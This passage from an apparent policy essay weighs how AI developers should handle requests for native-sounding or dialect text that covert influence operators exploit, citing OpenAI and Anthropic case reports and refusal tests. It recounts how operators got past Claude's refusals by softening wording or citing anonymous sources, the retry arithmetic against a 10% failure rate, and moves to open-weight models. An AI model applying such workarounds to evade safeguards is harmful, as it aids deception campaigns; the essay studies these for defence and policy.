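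The report mentioned a new Japanese hashtag meaning "right-wing symbiont", which OpenAI found on several platforms. In November, accounts began posting a more idiomatic version of it. One YouTube channel used the old version and then the new one on copies of the same video, so the operators had probably corrected their own wording. None of the posts seemed to come from OpenAI's models. The refusal therefore did not stop the campaign or keep the operators from improving their Japanese.

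It may still have delayed the campaign or made it worse, but there is no way to measure that. The campaign had little success in any case. No video that OpenAI found had more than four views, and the user reported that the platforms removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts within days.

ChatGPT later helped with the status report only by proofreading it. Refusing that too would probably have achieved little, because the campaign was already running. It might even have left OpenAI with less information. The company can read a prompt whether or not the model complies, but a user who is refused repeatedly may stop pasting in reports.

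Claude also refused some requests in the cases that Anthropic describes, and users often found a way around the refusal:

- In the Syrian case, it declined to create fake personas on a large scale and to help with covert interrogation, but it wrote the recruitment messages in dialect.
- A Turkish company building an election-manipulation platform for Malaysia wanted help with a dossier that Claude identified as material for political defamation. After the refusal, the operator negotiated milder wording and carried on.
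- In the Central African Republic, a Russian-speaking operator asked Claude to name real people as militants. When it refused, the operator attributed the claims to anonymous sources.

Users who can get a model to write a defamatory dossier by softening the wording of their request should have even less trouble getting it to write colloquial English, because that request contains nothing objectionable.

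### Tests of refusal

Companies test whether their models resist misuse. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) describes a test using 300 harmful requests about elections and 300 legitimate ones, such as writing campaign material. Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately to all of them and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 99.8%. In longer simulated conversations, in which a tester worked step by step towards an influence operation, the figures fell to 94% and 90%.

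A 10% failure rate matters more when a user can try again. If every attempt were independent, an operator would have a better than even chance of at least one success within seven attempts:

$$1 - 0.9^{7} \approx 52\%$$

Real attempts are not independent, and Anthropic monitors accounts, so it might ban a persistent user before the seventh attempt. But the high score on single requests is still the less useful guide to how the models would handle a determined operator.

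*SpecEval* (2025), an outside audit, found a similar weakness in an older model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The audit tested 16 models against developers' published rules, mainly by having each model judge its own answers. By its own judgement, GPT-4.1 scored 79% on average for following OpenAI's rules, but it scored lower on some important ones, including the rule against political manipulation.

None of these tests measures how models respond to requests for a dialect, a regional voice or better English, and no published evaluation seems to either. Researchers could run a fairly simple one by writing each of the six kinds of request in two versions, one with no stated purpose and one that mentions fake accounts, and submitting both in English, Russian, Chinese and Persian. A good model would refuse the deceptive version and help with the other. It would also treat users the same whatever language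 they wrote in, which is the result honest non-native writers would most need to know.

### The case for restricting imitation

A developer could have its models refuse to imitate members of a particular national, regional or social group, although none of the three companies goes this far. The people who ask for such imitations are mostly outsiders, because someone who belongs to a group, such as a nurse from Texas, seldom needs a model's help to sound like a member.

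Imitation also gives an operator local idioms and everyday details that a spelling checker can't supply, and whose absence might reveal a foreigner even when the grammar is correct. Once the text is online, readers can't see that a Russian speaker requested it. A social network usually discovers an operation when its posts are already circulating, as Anthropic points out, whereas a developer may see it while the operators are still preparing. Refusing at that stage could prevent harm that nobody would detect later, but it would also deny some novelists help with dialogue.

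The most serious objection is that people with good reasons to hide their origin would lose a means of protection. A Russian exile with family in Moscow might ask ChatGPT to remove any linguistic clues that they are Russian before criticising the government under a pseudonym. Russian operators made the same request, and it is about the most suspicious language request on record. People like the exile are right to worry about what their writing reveals. In one of Anthropic's surveillance cases, a company gave Claude batches of about 25 social media posts by people in Iran and the Gulf and had it infer each writer's location, demographic group and political views.

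A ban would also be hard to define, because American English is itself the speech of a national group and is roughly what models write by default. If the ban covered only dialects and minorities, it would mainly inconvenience people who write for those groups, such as a health department that wants its vaccination leaflet to sound natural to Jamaican readers. It would also do little to stop the Bangladeshi operator, who could already sound Bangladeshi without a model's help.

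### The case for acting only on deception

A developer could instead treat all six kinds of request as ordinary language help until there is evidence of deception. This approach is closest to the companies' current rules. A fake nurse's post is wrong because the nurse doesn't exist, whether the English is good or bad. A rule against deception applies equally to a Russian in St. Petersburg and an American advertising agency in Chicago, and it doesn't require the developer to judge where a user is from.

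A single request rarely reveals the deception. A request for one angry comment about electricity prices looks the same whether or not the user pays an American electricity bill. The lie usually becomes visible only when someone compares several requests or finds the text online under a false name. A developer that looked only at single requests would catch operators who announce their intentions, like the Kenyan, but miss the careful ones. Enforcing a rule against deception therefore requires some form of monitoring.

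### The case for counting the request as a signal

The remaining option is to help with the language but record the request as one piece of evidence about the account. A wish to sound American proves nothing by itself, but it can add to stronger evidence, such as comments from one account that appear online under several names. With this approach, the developer refuses nobody at the outset and uses its greatest advantage, the ability to see what one user does over months. Anthropic, for example, could see that the Kenyan operator had asked for batches of exactly 50 tweets in several sessions.

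An honest translator's account can look much like an influence operator's. Translators handle large numbers of texts for different regions, often write their instructions in another language, and produce first-person testimonials for clients they never name. Advertising firms are even harder to judge. In two of Anthropic's cases, a firm ran influence operations alongside its normal business, and the Kenyan operator used the same template to advertise shops. If requests to sound native raise an account's suspicion score, they will most often raise the scores of people who work between languages or write in their second one.

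### Rare misuse and the people who pay for it

No company has published how many people ask its models for native-sounding text, or what share of them are operators. The share must be tiny, since OpenAI reported only 30 covert operations in two and a half years. Suppose one such request in 100,000 comes from an operator, and some feature, such as a demand to remove all foreign traces, is ten times as common in operators' requests as in other users'. Only about one in 10,000 requests with that feature would come from an operator. The feature would be a real clue, but as with the troll classifiers, almost everyone it flagged would be innocent.

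The share of users who are honest probably differs a lot between kinds of request. Almost everyone who wants proofreading is honest. Far fewer honest people need 50 ready-to-post comments by invented voters, so refusing that request would inconvenience hardly anyone. Requests for imitation fall between these two, and without figures it is impossible to say how many novelists and translators a restriction would turn away for each operator it stopped.

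The three policies burden honest users in different ways. A ban on imitation causes many small refusals. Someone who wants a letter in natural American English might have to explain why, while a native speaker would have no reason to ask. Monitoring causes fewer errors, but they are more serious because a user can lose their whole account. OpenAI lets users appeal, but a person who depends on ChatGPT to write good English would have to write the appeal without it.

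Nobody seems to have measured either burden. Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). That total covers every kind of violation, including use from countries where Claude is not available, so it doesn't show how many bans concerned influence operations or how many were mistakes. Companies could make the question answerable by publishing how often they reverse bans, broken down by the language the user wrote in.

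### Privacy

OpenAI and Anthropic already monitor how people use their models. At Anthropic, automated classifiers look for violations and a team of investigators follows up. If the companies also treated language requests as a signal of misuse, their staff would read more drafts by people who have done nothing wrong. Those drafts can be very private. People ask for help with letters to doctors, landlords and immigration lawyers because they don't trust their own English with something important.

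To use the signal, a company would also have to keep some record of where users seem to come from and whom they want to sound like. OpenAI prohibits its customers from profiling people or inferring their sensitive attributes. The rule doesn't cover the company's own investigators, but the reasons for it still apply when the company does the profiling. A list of Russian or Persian speakers who wanted to hide their origin would contain some operators and many exiles, and the governments those exiles fled would want it.

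A restriction on imitation protects privacy best, because the model can refuse within the conversation without anyone having to read it. A rule against deception requires monitoring, but investigators can start with public posts and look only at the accounts that generated them.

### Where refused operators go

An operator whose request is refused can turn to another model. Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026) reports that Anthropic has seen users move to open-source models when its safeguards or enforcement created too much friction. After Anthropic cut off a surveillance project in Mali, the government ran its platform locally with other models. The user in the Takaichi case said teams in his or her province had experimented with the Chinese models DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, though OpenAI could not confirm this.

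Switching to a substitute can leave an operator worse off. Ordinary translation software may produce mistakes like the Burke Institute's "Svetofor coalition". Native speakers write better, but they expect pay and can talk to reporters, as insiders did about the Internet Research Agency and the Persian-language campaign run from Israel. An open-weight model has neither drawback, which makes it the most attractive substitute. It also deprives investigators of the prompts, which have been among their best evidence.

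AI companies can help each other find operators who switch from one company's model to another's. After OpenAI noticed that a banned user seemed to have returned to its platform, it tipped off Anthropic, which then found the Kenyan operator among its own users. This kind of cooperation isn't possible when an operator runs a model on a private computer.

Banning imitation probably drives operators away fastest, because they learn immediately from each refusal that they need another tool. An operator whose requests succeed has less reason to leave, and the developer can keep collecting evidence until it closes the account. In the meantime, though, the model helps the operation. That help may not matter much for ordinary social media posts. OpenAI found that six tweets from a single Rybar prompt received anywhere from 57 views to more than 150,000, apparently depending on how many followers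 each account had. The help matters far more to someone recruiting informants in a dialect they can't speak, and waiting for more evidence then could put people in danger.

Because of these differences, it makes more sense to judge a request by the deception and harm it would serve than by how native the result will sound. A model should refuse to write batches of posts from invented voters, or to help recruit informants, in any language and for any user. Proofreading, translation and help with dialect should remain available without an explanation, and asking for them should not be a reason to review anyone's account. Once investigators have found one user's comments online under five names, a request to hide every trace of Russian becomes useful evidence that the user meant to deceive.
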